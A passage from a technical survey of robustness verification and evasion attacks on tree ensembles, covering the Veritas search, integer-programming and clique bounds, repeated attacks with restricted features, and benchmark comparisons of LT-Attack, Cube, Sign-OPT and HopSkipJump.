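*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification can take far longer than training. The study ran the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues with SCIP, an open-source solver. In its first tests, on random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9, verification time grew with both the depth and the number of trees, either exponentially or as a large power.

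The study then trained eight kinds of tree ensemble on six datasets and checked each at a fixed radius. Most forests took roughly ten times as long to verify as ordinary boosted trees. Two fast methods for training robust forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. The models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the results don't separate the effect of size on verification time from the effect of type.

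Verification takes more computation when developers compare many settings, because they have to verify a new model for each one. The study suggests using the method of Chen and colleagues for these intermediate checks, or verifying fewer inputs. However, an approximate check could change which settings look best, because the bound may be tighter on some models than on others.

Some recent papers study different questions about tree ensembles. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) analyzes their sensitivity symbolically. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) calculates certified radii for a linear model based on the paths that inputs take through the trees. These radii measure distance between paths instead of between the original features, and they apply to the linear model, not the forest. They are therefore not lower bounds on the forest's $r^*$, and we can't use them to judge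 an l-infinity attack.

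## Graph search with bounds on both sides, and repeated attacks

LT-Attack never proves that a region is safe, and the clique method of Chen and colleagues produces an adversarial example only if it merges all the trees. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, by Devos, Meert and Davis, describes Veritas, a search that can both prove regions safe and find adversarial examples. It builds leaf tuples one leaf at a time, always extending the most promising tuple. The unfinished tuples limit how far any input within a given radius can push the total, and each finished tuple corresponds to real inputs, so even a search that stops early can give a bound on $r^*$.

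### Partial tuples and their scores

Veritas works at a fixed radius. It searches for the highest total that any input within that radius can reach if the original input is in class −1, and the lowest if it is in class +1.

A search state is a partial leaf tuple, with one leaf from each of the first $m$ trees. The boxes of these leaves must share a point within the radius. The search starts from the empty tuple. To expand a state, Veritas takes the next tree and creates a new state for each leaf whose box overlaps the shared box.

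Each state $s$ gets a score $f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$, where

$$g(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} v^{(k)}, \qquad h(s) = \sum_{k=m+1}^{K} \max\{\text{values of the leaves of tree } k \text{ that overlap the box of } s\}.$$

The first part adds up the values of the leaves already chosen. The second part adds the best value from each remaining tree, considering only leaves compatible with the chosen ones. The leaves used for $h$ may contradict each other, so the score can be too high. It can't be too low, because any completion of the tuple must use leaves compatible with those already chosen.

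Veritas keeps a list of states it has not yet expanded and always expands the one with the highest score. This is A*, a standard search algorithm. In the toy ensemble at radius 3.5, tree A has only leaf A1 within reach, while trees B and C have all their leaves. The search creates these states:

| State | Chosen leaves, $g$ | Remaining trees, $h$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | −4 + 3 + 2 | +1 |
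| A1 | −4 | 3 + 2 | +1 |
| A1, B1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| A1, B2 | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| **A1, B3** | **−1** | **+2** | **+1** |
| A1, B3, C1 | −2 | none | −2 |
| **A1, B3, C2** | **+1** | **none** | **+1** |

Veritas expands the empty state, then (A1), then (A1, B3). The complete tuple (A1, B3, C2) is now at the top of the list with a total of +1. No other state in the list can lead to more than −2, so +1 is the highest total within the radius. It is positive, so points such as $(2, 3.2)$ are adversarial.

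At radius 3, leaf B3 is out of reach. After two expansions, the list contains (A1, B1) with a score of −2 and (A1, B2) with a score of −3. Neither can lead to a positive total, so the radius is safe and the search can stop without completing any tuple.

The score of the empty state equals the tree-by-tree bound of Andriushchenko and Hein, which can't prove that radius 3 is safe. The search improves on this bound because C2 no longer counts once a state contains B1. This works with the toy trees in any order, since Veritas checks each new leaf against all the chosen ones, but a bad order can make the search expand more states.

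In the worst case, the number of states in Veritas's search grows exponentially with the number of trees, as it does for the clique method. But the clique method must list every combination of leaves in its groups before it can merge them further. Veritas needs only $m - 1$ smaller states to reach a state with $m$ leaves, and it ignores states with low scores.

### What an interrupted search proves

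Every valid tuple within the radius is either complete already or an extension of a state in the list. The highest score in the list is therefore an upper limit on the total, whenever the search stops. In the toy ensemble, there are three possible outcomes:

- If the upper limit is 0 or lower, the radius is safe and is a lower bound on $r^*$.
- If the search has completed a tuple with a positive total, the distance to that tuple's region is an upper bound on $r^*$.
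- Otherwise, the radius remains undecided, and more time may settle it.

Plain A* can take a long time to complete a tuple. On a model with hundreds of trees, a state with few leaves has a very optimistic score, so the search may keep expanding short states. To find examples sooner, Veritas can use the score $g(s) + w\,h(s)$, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which favours longer tuples. Each time the search completes a tuple, it can raise $w$ and continue with the same list. Devos, Meert and Davis use this version mainly to find examples, because plain A* usually gives better upper limits.

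They also state that the true maximum is at most the total found divided by $w$. This holds only if the sum of the chosen leaves is never negative. In the toy ensemble at radius 3, the highest total is −2, and dividing it by $w = 0.5$ gives −4, which is too low to be an upper limit. Adding a constant to each tree's leaves can make them all non-negative, and the constants can be subtracted from the final total, but the guarantee then applies to the shifted total.

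*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) describes a version that avoids this problem. It selects from all states whose score is within a fixed margin of the best and can, for example, expand the longest. The first complete tuple it finds is within that margin of the maximum, whatever the signs of the leaf values.

This version also skips trees that have only one leaf left within reach. In the toy ensemble at radius 3.5, the search skips tree A, and choosing B1 leaves only one reachable leaf in tree C, so it skips that tree too. It then finds the maximum after two expansions instead of three.

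Like the integer program, Veritas can also enforce rules that link features. It drops a state as soon as no input in its box obeys the rules. Suppose again that $x_1 > 1$ and $x_2 > 3$ cannot both hold. The search at radius 3.5 then drops A1, B3, C2, and the highest remaining total is −2, so the radius is safe.

### From one radius to the minimal distance

Veritas maximises the total, so the example it finds may not be the closest adversarial one. At radius 8, the highest total in the toy ensemble is +7, which the search can reach through A2, B3, C2 at distance 4 or A4, B3, C2 at distance 6. The nearest adversarial region is at distance 3, but its total is only +1. One search at a large radius can therefore give a loose upper bound on $r^*$.

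Bisection over radii, which the clique method also uses, solves this. The largest radius proved safe is a lower bound on $r^*$, and the distance to the closest adversarial example found is an upper bound. If a search runs out of time, bisection moves to a smaller radius, which may weaken the lower bound but can't make it wrong.

In the toy ensemble, a bisection between 0 and 7 starts at 3.5 and finds A1, B3, C2. This tuple's region begins at distance 3, so the upper bound is already 3. Testing radius 3 next would prove that $r^* = 3$. Plain halving would test 1.75 and 2.625 next and only approach 3.

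An early version of *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, from 2020, tests this on a boosted model for the ten MNIST digits, with 50 trees of depth 5. Each of 1,260 runs compares the predicted digit with one other digit. A run takes ten steps, each limited to 10 seconds and 4 GB of memory. Veritas proved its distance optimal in 99% of the runs. This was possible because grey values are whole numbers, so the bounds only have to leave one whole number between them.

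The clique method's limits on the total were looser at every step, but this changed the bisection in only 15.5% of the runs. In the rest, both methods gave the same lower bound on the distance, because a tighter limit helps only if it moves the result below zero.

### Speed and tightness

The published version compares Veritas with the integer program and the clique method on seven datasets. The boosted models have the same number and depth of trees as Chen and colleagues' models, but newly tuned learning rates, so the distances aren't comparable with those in the earlier tables. The table gives each method's mean lower bound as a share of the mean exact distance, and the mean time per input.

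| Dataset | Inputs | Integer program: time | Clique method: bound | Clique method: time | Veritas: bound | Veritas: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 500 | 37.3 s | 56.9% | 2.88 s | 99.2% | 0.51 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 900 | 85.2 s | 86.8% | 0.25 s | 90.8% | 6.47 s |
| HIGGS | 100 | 2,640 s | 46.3% | 2.87 s | 88.1% | 1.45 s |
| ijcnn | 500 | 9.3 s | 90.0% | 2.82 s | 99.5% | 0.33 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 900 | 30.2 s | 83.5% | 4.26 s | 85.5% | 2.21 s |
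| webspam | 500 | 36.2 s | 68.5% | 1.17 s | 94.7% | 1.34 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 500 | 0.66 s | 91.7% | 0.07 s | 95.1% | 1.60 s |

Veritas gives the tighter bound on every dataset and is faster than the clique method on four of them. The improvement is largest on covtype, HIGGS and webspam, where the clique method reaches at most 68.5%. On the three image datasets, Veritas adds only 2 to 4 percentage points. The difference may arise because trees that share a few features often contradict each other, and Veritas checks for contradictions each time it adds a leaf.

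The integer program is faster than Veritas on the digits 2 and 6, although this model has 1,000 trees. Devos, Meert and Davis say the reason is unclear. The number of trees alone evidently does not reliably predict how long an exact solution takes.

In these experiments, the integer-programming solver's upper and lower bounds stayed far apart until just before it finished. Solving all the inputs exactly took 114 hours. Stopping each run once the lower bound reached 80% of the upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its lower bounds were within 20% of the exact distance.

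Veritas's running time is also easier to control. On ten covtype inputs, the clique method took 0.43 seconds on average when it merged trees in pairs over two rounds. A third round raised this to 11 seconds, and a fourth ran out of memory at 8 GiB. The clique method has no setting that gives a time in between, whereas Veritas can stop after any expansion. Veritas never used more than 150 MiB of memory in these experiments.

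These results all concern lower bounds, so they don't show how close Veritas's examples come to $r^*$ on the larger models, or whether LT-Attack would have found closer ones in the same time.

### Attacks that aim for a particular class

With more than two classes, an attacker may want a particular wrong label. Earlier methods split this problem into pairs, checking separately whether the target class can outscore each other class. Devos and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because each comparison may need a different input.

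They give an example of a forest that uses age, height and body mass index and doesn't predict class 0 for any input. For one person, classes 0, 1 and 2 get 15, 6 and 18 votes, so class 0 beats class 1 but loses to class 2. For a taller person, the votes are 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 beats class 2 but loses to class 1.

Their extension of Veritas compares all the classes at once. To compute the score, it adds the highest possible remaining votes to the target's total and the lowest possible to each rival's, then subtracts the strongest rival's total from the target's. The score can overestimate the target's lead but never underestimate it, so the search still gives a valid upper limit.

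On six standard datasets, the pairwise method was inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for forests. In these cases, the target class could beat each rival separately, but none of the inputs the method found belonged to the target class. Devos and colleagues describe such results as incorrect.

The problem doesn't affect $r^*$ as defined here, which allows any wrong label. An input is adversarial if at least one other class beats the original, so comparing the original class with each of the others and taking the smallest distance gives exactly $r^*$.

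Searching all classes together takes longer than searching them in pairs on boosted models, which have separate trees for each class. On the ten MNIST digits, a targeted joint search took 0.84 seconds on average, while all the pairwise searches together took less than 0.01 seconds. Forests use the same trees for all classes, and the joint search was sometimes faster on them.

### The same few features

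All the methods described so far start from scratch for each input, but measuring a model's robustness can require attacking thousands of inputs. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) looked for information they could reuse across attacks. They used the integer program to generate 10,000 adversarial examples each for the MNIST and webspam datasets. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

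Some parts of an ensemble seem unusually sensitive, so crossing a few thresholds there changes the total a lot. Once an attacker knows which features are involved, the search can leave all others at their original values.

Fixing a feature makes the trees smaller. At each node that tests a fixed feature, the input can go only one way, so the algorithm removes the node and the branch the input can't reach. If we fix $x_2 = 0$ in the toy ensemble, tree B loses its first split and leaf B3. The integer program then needs fewer variables, and Veritas has fewer leaves to combine.

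To choose the features, Cascioli and colleagues first attack 100 inputs without restrictions and count how often each feature changes. They then take the top 5% of features and test them on another 100 inputs. If the restricted search misses more than 15 adversarial examples that the full search finds, they try the top 10%, then 20% and 30%, each time on new inputs.

If a set passes, they can be 90% confident that the restricted search misses fewer than 25% of all inputs. The margin between 15% and 25% allows for chance in a sample of 100. If even the top 30% fails, they use the top 40% without another test, so the guarantee doesn't cover that set. They had to use the top 40% in 15 of 200 experiments.

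### What a restricted search proves

Any adversarial example from the smaller trees is also adversarial for the full model. The fixed features keep their original values, so the example follows only the remaining branches, and both models give it the same total. Its distance is therefore an upper bound on $r^*$.

But the restricted search may miss a closer example that changes other features. With $x_2$ fixed, the nearest adversarial region of the toy ensemble is at distance 4, so even an exact solver returns 4 instead of 3. The solver proves only that no adversarial example is closer when $x_1$ alone changes, which gives no lower bound on $r^*$.

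At radius 3.5, the restricted search on $x_1$ finds nothing, although the full search finds A1, B3, C2. To handle such failures, Cascioli and colleagues also test a version that limits the restricted search to 1 second for the integer program or 0.1 seconds for Veritas, then runs the full search for up to a minute if the restricted search fails. This version finds an adversarial example within the radius whenever the full search can.

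The guarantee covers whether an example exists, not how far away it is, so the fallback version is safe for counting how many inputs are vulnerable at a fixed radius. But with an exact solver, it overestimates the mean of $r^*$ whenever a restricted search succeeds but misses the nearest example.

An exact solver could still find the minimum by using the restricted result as its starting solution for the full problem. This would keep the proof of optimality but save less time. With Veritas, the restriction usually made the distances slightly smaller, which is possible because Veritas doesn't minimise distance.

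### Speed-ups and missed inputs

Cascioli and colleagues attacked up to 10,000 test inputs on each of ten datasets with 33 to 784 features. The boosted models had 50 trees of depth 4 to 6. The forests had 50 trees of depth 10, or at most 25 trees for the integer program. The table gives the range over the ten datasets. An input counts as missed if the restricted search reports that no adversarial example exists but the full search finds one.

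| Attack and model | Speed-up, restricted only | Speed-up with fallback | Inputs that need the full search | Inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program, XGBoost | 2.4 to 6.6 | 1.6 to 5.5 | 2.1% to 15.5% | 1.9% to 10.1% |
| Integer program, forest | 2.7 to 25.4 | 1.0 to 7.2 | under 1% to 81.5% | under 1% to 10.7% |
| Veritas, XGBoost | 1.6 to 19.9 | 1.4 to 3.8 | 1.6% to 12.2% | 1.4% to 11.8% |
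| Veritas, forest | 2.9 to 35.9 | 1.0 to 4.5 | 4.9% to 33.6% | 2.0% to 10.8% |

On average, the restricted search used 19.1% of the features and missed 6.4% of the inputs. For the boosted MNIST model, it cut the integer program's time for 10,000 inputs from 20 minutes to 3.2 minutes, or to 3.6 minutes with the fallback.

The missed share excludes searches that timed out. On the HIGGS forest, the restricted integer program missed only 1.4% of the inputs but timed out on 69.6%. The fallback version then had to run the full search on most inputs as well, and it saved no time. Both the fallback version and the full search alone reached the six-hour overall limit with more than 80% of the inputs untested.

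The percentages also refer to all inputs, including those with no adversarial example within the radius. If only half the inputs are vulnerable, missing 6% of all inputs means missing 12% of the vulnerable ones.

The restriction helps more as models grow. In tests on MNIST, the full search's running time grew much faster than the restricted search's as trees were added or made deeper. Pigmans's attempt to reuse starting points in LT-Attack had mixed results. Reusing features may work better because the earlier attacks only have to show which features matter, not where the nearest region is.

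### Reusing results across radii

An attacker can also reuse earlier results when choosing a radius for a whole dataset. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* uses the integer program to find the radius at which attacks lower a forest's accuracy by 10%. After each round, the algorithm estimates a new radius from the success rates so far. It stores the smallest successful change for each input, so it can skip inputs whose stored change fits within the new radius. For the others, the solver starts from the stored change.

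The estimated radius depended little on the number of trees once there were enough. Using a tenth of the trees made the search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. A smaller forest is therefore useful for choosing the radius of an experiment, but a distance measured on it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on $r^*$ for the larger forest.

### Exact solvers without integer programming

Several exact methods use neither integer programming nor a graph. One translates the trees into logical formulas and gives them to a general solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which handles logic and arithmetic together. Devos and colleagues write that this tends to be slower than integer programming, often by a lot. Constraint programming is more promising. Khouna and colleagues tested it in 2026, and it beat an integer program on forests, though for a different distance.

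*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents Silva, a tool that follows whole boxes of inputs through the trees instead of single points. Silva can give a complete answer at a fixed radius and output concrete attacks. Devos, Meert and Davis left it out of their comparison because it doesn't estimate the minimal distance. Silva's published tests on MNIST cover only changes of less than one grey level out of 255.

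Another approach is to train models that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces "large-spread" ensembles, which keep the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature far apart. Exact verification of these ensembles takes polynomial time. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues extend the idea from simple majority votes to boosted trees.

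For the l-infinity distance, if these thresholds are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the allowed range of each feature contains thresholds from at most one tree. An attacker can then choose the worst leaf of each tree without affecting the others, so the tree-by-tree bound is exact. The NP-completeness result still holds for ensembles in general, and the method can't verify an existing model that doesn't meet the condition.

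In the toy ensemble, the thresholds for $x_1$ are −2 in tree B, 1 in tree C, and 4, 5 and 6 in tree A. Thresholds from different trees are at least 3 apart, so the condition holds for any radius below 1.5.

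## Results of the attacks on the same models

The papers that introduce these attacks test them on different models, so their figures are rarely directly comparable. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues ran six methods on the same boosted trees: the decision-based attacks Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, the score-based Cube attack, RBA-Appr, LT-Attack and the integer program (MILP), which finds $r^*$ exactly.

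### Models, inputs and settings

The benchmark covers nine public datasets, from breast-cancer records with 546 training examples to HIGGS with 10.5 million. Zhang and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1. For each dataset, they took one standard and one robustly trained boosted model from Chen and colleagues and trained their own random forest. A tenth dataset of production-line measurements, bosch, appears only with robust training.

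The averages cover 500 test inputs for standard boosted models, 5,000 for robust ones and 100 for forests, or the whole test set if it is smaller. Each task ran on 20 processor threads. The methods differ in what they need and in how much they query the model:

| Method | What the attacker needs | Starts per input | Queries per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | Predicted labels | 1 | 200 |
| HopSkipJump | Predicted labels | 1 | 100 to 632 |
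| Cube | Scores | 20 | 100 |
| RBA-Appr | The whole model and training data | does not apply | does not apply |
| LT-Attack | The whole model | 20 | work equal to about 1 |
| MILP | The whole model | does not apply | does not apply |

### Standard boosted trees

The table gives mean l-infinity distances, with the distance ratio in brackets.

| Dataset (features) | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RBA-Appr | Cube | LT-Attack | Exact $r^*$ |
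|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (10) | 0.258 (1.16) | 0.256 (1.15) | 0.247 (1.11) | 0.530 (2.39) | 0.235 (1.06) | 0.222 |
| Diabetes (8) | 0.083 (1.48) | 0.078 (1.39) | 0.113 (2.02) | 0.080 (1.43) | 0.059 (1.05) | 0.056 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 (784) | 0.480 (7.38) | 0.277 (4.26) | 0.963 (14.8) | 0.143 (2.20) | 0.097 (1.49) | 0.065 |
| ijcnn (22) | 0.043 (1.39) | 0.043 (1.39) | 0.074 (2.39) | 0.035 (1.13) | 0.033 (1.06) | 0.031 |
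| MNIST, ten digits (784) | 0.195 (13.9) | 0.117 (8.36) | 0.983 (70.2) | 0.056 (4.00) | 0.029 (2.07) | 0.014 |
| Fashion-MNIST (784) | 0.155 (11.9) | 0.065 (5.00) | 0.607 (46.7) | 0.038 (2.92) | 0.028 (2.15) | 0.013 |
| webspam (254) | 0.013 (16.3) | 0.023 (28.8) | 0.051 (63.8) | 0.003 (3.75) | 0.001 (1.25) | 0.0008 |
| covtype (54) | 0.047 (1.68) | 0.074 (2.64) | 0.086 (3.07) | 0.036 (1.29) | 0.032 (1.14) | 0.028 |
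| HIGGS (28) | 0.009 (2.25) | 0.012 (3.00) | 0.099 (24.8) | 0.005 (1.25) | 0.004 (1.00) | 0.004 |

LT-Attack finds the smallest mean distance of the five attacks on every dataset, and its lead over the label-only attacks grows with the number of features. On the three datasets with at most 22 features, the better of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump has a mean distance 9% to 32% larger than LT-Attack's. On the four with 254 or more, its mean distance is 2.3 to 13 times LT-Attack's. Each extra feature adds a direction that a label-only attack has to estimate from noisy answers, while LT-Attack can read from the model which trees keep it from getting closer to the original input. HIGGS fits this pattern less well, since it has only 28 features but Sign-OPT's mean distance is still more than twice LT-Attack's.

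The Cube attack closes much of the gap between the label-only attacks and LT-Attack without reading the trees. It comes second on seven of the nine datasets, and on the ten digits its distance is less than half of HopSkipJump's and about twice LT-Attack's. Part of LT-Attack's advantage over the label-only attacks therefore probably comes from seeing scores and making jumps wide enough to cross thresholds.

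Access to the trees does not guarantee a good result. RBA-Appr needs more access than any other method, but it ranks last on eight datasets.

These are the mean times per input, in seconds unless marked:

| Dataset | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RBA-Appr | Cube | LT-Attack | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.308 | 0.070 | 0.0008 | 0.230 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| Diabetes | 0.343 | 0.066 | 0.0009 | 0.240 | 0.002 | 0.084 |
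| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 2.73 | 1.23 | 0.155 | 2.43 | 0.222 | 28.7 |
| ijcnn | 0.313 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.334 | 0.007 | 6.60 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 3.70 | 28.7 | 4.11 | 4.42 | 0.237 | 375 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.38 | 1.81 | 5.55 | 5.45 | 0.370 | 15 min |
| webspam | 1.01 | 0.445 | 0.720 | 0.866 | 0.051 | 27.5 |
| covtype | 0.508 | 0.209 | 3.05 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 10 min |
| HIGGS | 0.465 | 0.157 | 55.3 | 0.862 | 0.036 | 52 min |

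RBA-Appr is faster than LT-Attack on the three smallest training sets, but it slows down as the training data grow. LT-Attack is the fastest on the other six.

On the smallest models, an attacker with full access does not need an approximate attack. MILP solves the breast-cancer model exactly in 13 milliseconds, while Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and Cube take longer and give worse answers. On HIGGS, however, MILP takes about 87,000 times as long as LT-Attack.

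HopSkipJump's running time on the ten digits is doubtful. The table lists 28.7 seconds, with a note that the running time fluctuates, but the paper's introduction gives 1.8 seconds. The lower figure is closer to HopSkipJump's times on the other image models, including 1.68 seconds on the robust ten-digit model. LT-Attack is about 8 times faster than HopSkipJump by the lower figure and 121 times faster by the higher one.

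### Robustly trained boosted trees

| Dataset | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RBA-Appr | Cube | LT-Attack | Exact $r^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.403 (1.00) | 0.405 (1.01) | 0.405 (1.01) | 0.888 (2.21) | 0.404 (1.01) | 0.401 |
| Diabetes | 0.119 (1.06) | 0.123 (1.10) | 0.138 (1.23) | 0.230 (2.05) | 0.113 (1.01) | 0.112 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.588 (1.88) | 0.470 (1.50) | 0.671 (2.14) | 0.337 (1.08) | 0.333 (1.06) | 0.313 |
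| ijcnn | 0.032 (1.45) | 0.030 (1.36) | 0.032 (1.45) | 0.027 (1.23) | 0.025 (1.14) | 0.022 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.513 (1.90) | 0.389 (1.44) | 0.690 (2.56) | 0.296 (1.10) | 0.290 (1.07) | 0.270 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.254 (3.34) | 0.154 (2.03) | 0.596 (7.84) | 0.101 (1.33) | 0.095 (1.25) | 0.076 |
| webspam | 0.047 (3.13) | 0.043 (2.87) | 0.061 (4.07) | 0.020 (1.33) | 0.017 (1.13) | 0.015 |
| covtype | 0.064 (1.42) | 0.080 (1.78) | 0.093 (2.07) | 0.055 (1.22) | 0.047 (1.04) | 0.045 |
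| bosch | 0.343 (3.43) | 0.337 (3.37) | 0.533 (5.33) | 0.158 (1.58) | 0.143 (1.43) | 0.100 |
| HIGGS | 0.015 (1.67) | 0.016 (1.78) | 0.048 (5.33) | 0.012 (1.33) | 0.010 (1.11) | 0.009 |

The Cube attack comes close to LT-Attack except on breast cancer and diabetes, where its distance is about twice as large. On both digit models, its distance is only 1% to 2% larger, although LT-Attack is 8 to 17 times faster. Sign-OPT beats LT-Attack only on breast cancer, where its distance is 0.001 smaller.

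On the ten digits, all five ratios are much lower for the robust model than for the standard one, but not every attack gets closer to the exact distance. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so no pixel can change by more than 1 and no ratio can exceed $1/r^*$, a limit that falls from 71 for the standard model to 3.7 for the robust one. The gap between Sign-OPT's distance and the exact one grows from 0.181 to 0.243, and HopSkipJump's grows from 0.103 to 0.119, while Cube's shrinks from 0.042 to 0.026.

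A weak attack can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of how much robust training helped. On the ten digits, the exact mean distance rose about 19-fold. The measured rise was 10-fold with LT-Attack, 5-fold with Cube and less than 3-fold with Sign-OPT, because these attacks overestimate the standard model's robustness far more than the robust model's. RBA-Appr's distance fell from 0.983 to 0.690, which would wrongly suggest that robust training made the model easier to attack.

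### Random forests

Zhang and colleagues tested only Cube, LT-Attack and MILP on forests, so their benchmark doesn't show how label-only attacks do there.

| Dataset | Cube | LT-Attack | Exact $r^*$ | Time, LT-Attack | Time, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.797 | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.001 s | 0.008 s |
| Diabetes | 0.159 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 0.002 s | 0.054 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.121 | 0.041 s | 0.335 s |
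| ijcnn | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.003 s | 0.338 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.056 s | 21.4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.084 s | 34.1 s |
| webspam | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.023 s | 2.63 s |
| covtype | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.037 s | 72.2 s |
| HIGGS | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.011 s | 20.9 s |

On forests, LT-Attack's mean perturbation is at most 17% above the exact solver's, and on three datasets the two agree to three decimal places. The exact solver is also faster on forests, taking 21 seconds on HIGGS compared with 52 minutes for the boosted model. One possible reason is that each tree in a forest predicts the class on its own, while later trees in a boosted model correct earlier ones. These corrections make the model's total score rise and fall on the way to another class, giving a greedy search more places to get stuck.

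### Changes that the l-infinity distance ignores

The l-infinity distance measures only the largest change to any pixel, so it leaves out the generic attacks' needless smaller changes to other pixels. Under the Euclidean distance, the ratios on the standard ten-digit model are 28 for Sign-OPT, 34 for HopSkipJump, 7.2 for Cube and 1.7 for LT-Attack. If we add up all the changes instead, Sign-OPT's ratio is 110.

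Even on the robust ten-digit model, where the two attacks nearly tie in l-infinity distance, Cube's examples have a mean Euclidean distance of 1.33, compared with 0.932 for LT-Attack's. This comparison is a little unfair to Cube because it searches only for small l-infinity changes, while LT-Attack searched separately for each distance.

### How precise the ratios are

Each ratio is calculated from two rounded averages, so the true ratio may differ. On standard HIGGS, both averages round to 0.004, giving a ratio of 1.00, but each could be anywhere from 0.0035 to 0.0045, so the true ratio could be as high as 1.29. On webspam, it could be as high as 2. Rounding matters less on the ten digits, where the true ratio is between 1.97 and 2.19.

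A ratio of averages also gives the most weight to the inputs that are hardest to attack. Suppose two inputs have minimal distances of 0.01 and 0.19, and an attack finds adversarial examples at distances of 0.03 and 0.19. The ratio of the averages is only 1.1, although the attack's distance for the more vulnerable input is three times the minimum.

The sample sizes also differ. On four of the standard models, MILP ran on 50 inputs and the attacks mostly ran on 500. This affects the ratios more than the ranking of the attacks, because the attacks nearly always ran on the same inputs as each other.

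Sampling matters more for comparisons between models. In the two main tables, $r^*$ on ijcnn falls from 0.031 to 0.022 with robust training. However, the exact means that Zhang and colleagues report over 500 inputs rise from 0.031 to 0.036. The exact mean for the robust breast-cancer model also varies between tables, from 0.401 to 0.415, even though the whole test set has only 137 inputs. A NeurIPS reviewer objected to the small samples, and these differences support the objection.

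The label-only attacks were also at a disadvantage because they had one start each, while Cube and LT-Attack had 20. With 20 starts, HopSkipJump would need about 36 seconds per image on Fashion-MNIST, roughly 100 times as long as LT-Attack.

Zhang and colleagues compare running times because queries, the usual measure of a black-box attack's efficiency, are hard to count for an attack that reads the leaves directly. Running time is the right measure for a developer testing a model on a local machine. An outsider attacking a remote service may care more about queries, since the service can limit or log them.

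### A rerun with retrained models

In *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Blerta Lindqvist retrained the models in 2023 with the same parameters and ran MILP, LT-Attack, Cube, OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump on the nine datasets, mainly to test a defence.

The generic attacks did better this time. On standard Fashion-MNIST, Sign-OPT's mean distance fell from 0.155 to 0.064, and HopSkipJump's fell from 0.065 to 0.039. Retraining may have changed $r^*$, but Cube's mean distance barely changed, from 0.038 to 0.036. Sign-OPT's distance therefore fell from 4.1 to 1.8 times Cube's, and HopSkipJump's from 1.7 to 1.1 times. The results for the digits 2 and 6 show a similar shift. The size of LT-Attack's lead over label-only attacks in 2020 may thus depend partly on how Zhang and colleagues ran those attacks.

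On the robust image models, Cube did slightly better than LT-Attack, with 0.281 against 0.292 on the ten digits and 0.094 against 0.096 on Fashion-MNIST. This supports the earlier finding that the two attacks are nearly equal on these models.

The rerun is less useful for distance ratios because its averages include only examples that changed the model's label, and many of MILP's examples did not. On robust Fashion-MNIST, 97.7% of MILP's examples left the label unchanged. Since MILP attacked at most 50 images, its mean of 0.104 must come from a single image. The cause may be a numerical mismatch, because MILP's examples end just past a threshold and XGBoost sometimes fails to detect such a small step. This is at least as likely as Lindqvist's suggestion that trees with more splits make it harder for MILP to find a solution, since a solver that finishes has found the nearest adversarial region.

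Later work on tree ensembles often addresses a different problem. Cascioli and colleagues, for example, look for any adversarial example within a radius that the user chooses, so their results can't be added to these tables.

### What an outsider can do

LT-Attack is useless against an unknown model, as another NeurIPS reviewer objected. This limits what an outsider could achieve, but it doesn't matter for estimating $r^*$.

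An attacker who can't see the trees can attack a substitute model instead. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes this attack on a random forest. The attacker collects similar data, or extracts information from the target, and trains a neural network on it. The network has useful gradients, so the attacker can create adversarial examples for it and try them on the forest. Some will work, because models trained on similar data tend to divide the input space in similar ways.

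A common way to create the examples is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by the full radius in the direction that increases the substitute's loss $L$:

$$x' = x_0 + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_0)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind and keeps the result within the radius.

Suppose the attacker's substitute for the toy ensemble predicts +1 whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is above 4. FGSM raises both features equally and flips the substitute's label at any radius above 2, but it flips the ensemble's label only at radii above 3. A radius of 3.5 fools both models, but the smallest change that fools the substitute ends just past $(2, 2)$, where the ensemble's total is −3. An outsider who trained a substitute ensemble and ran LT-Attack on it would have the same problem, because the result would stop just past the substitute's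 thresholds, and the target's thresholds may lie slightly further out.

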